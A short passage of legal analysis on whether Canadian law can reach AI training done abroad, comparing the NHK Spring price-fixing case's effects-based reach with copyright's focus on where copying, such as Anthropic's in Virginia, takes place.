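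The Supreme Court might settle part of the question in *NHK Spring*, the hard-drive case, where it must decide whether Canadian competition law covers a foreign conspiracy that raised prices in Canada. CIPPIC says the manufacturers made about 96 per cent of the world's supply of the component, and the plaintiffs say the overcharge reached Canadian buyers through the supply chain. A broad ruling would encourage the publishers to argue that losses in Canada bring foreign training within Canadian law. But price-fixing is unlawful because of its effect on a market, while copyright gives an owner control over particular acts, such as making a copy. Anthropic could therefore accept that a foreign cartel can break Canadian law through its effects and still argue that American law governs a copy made in Virginia.
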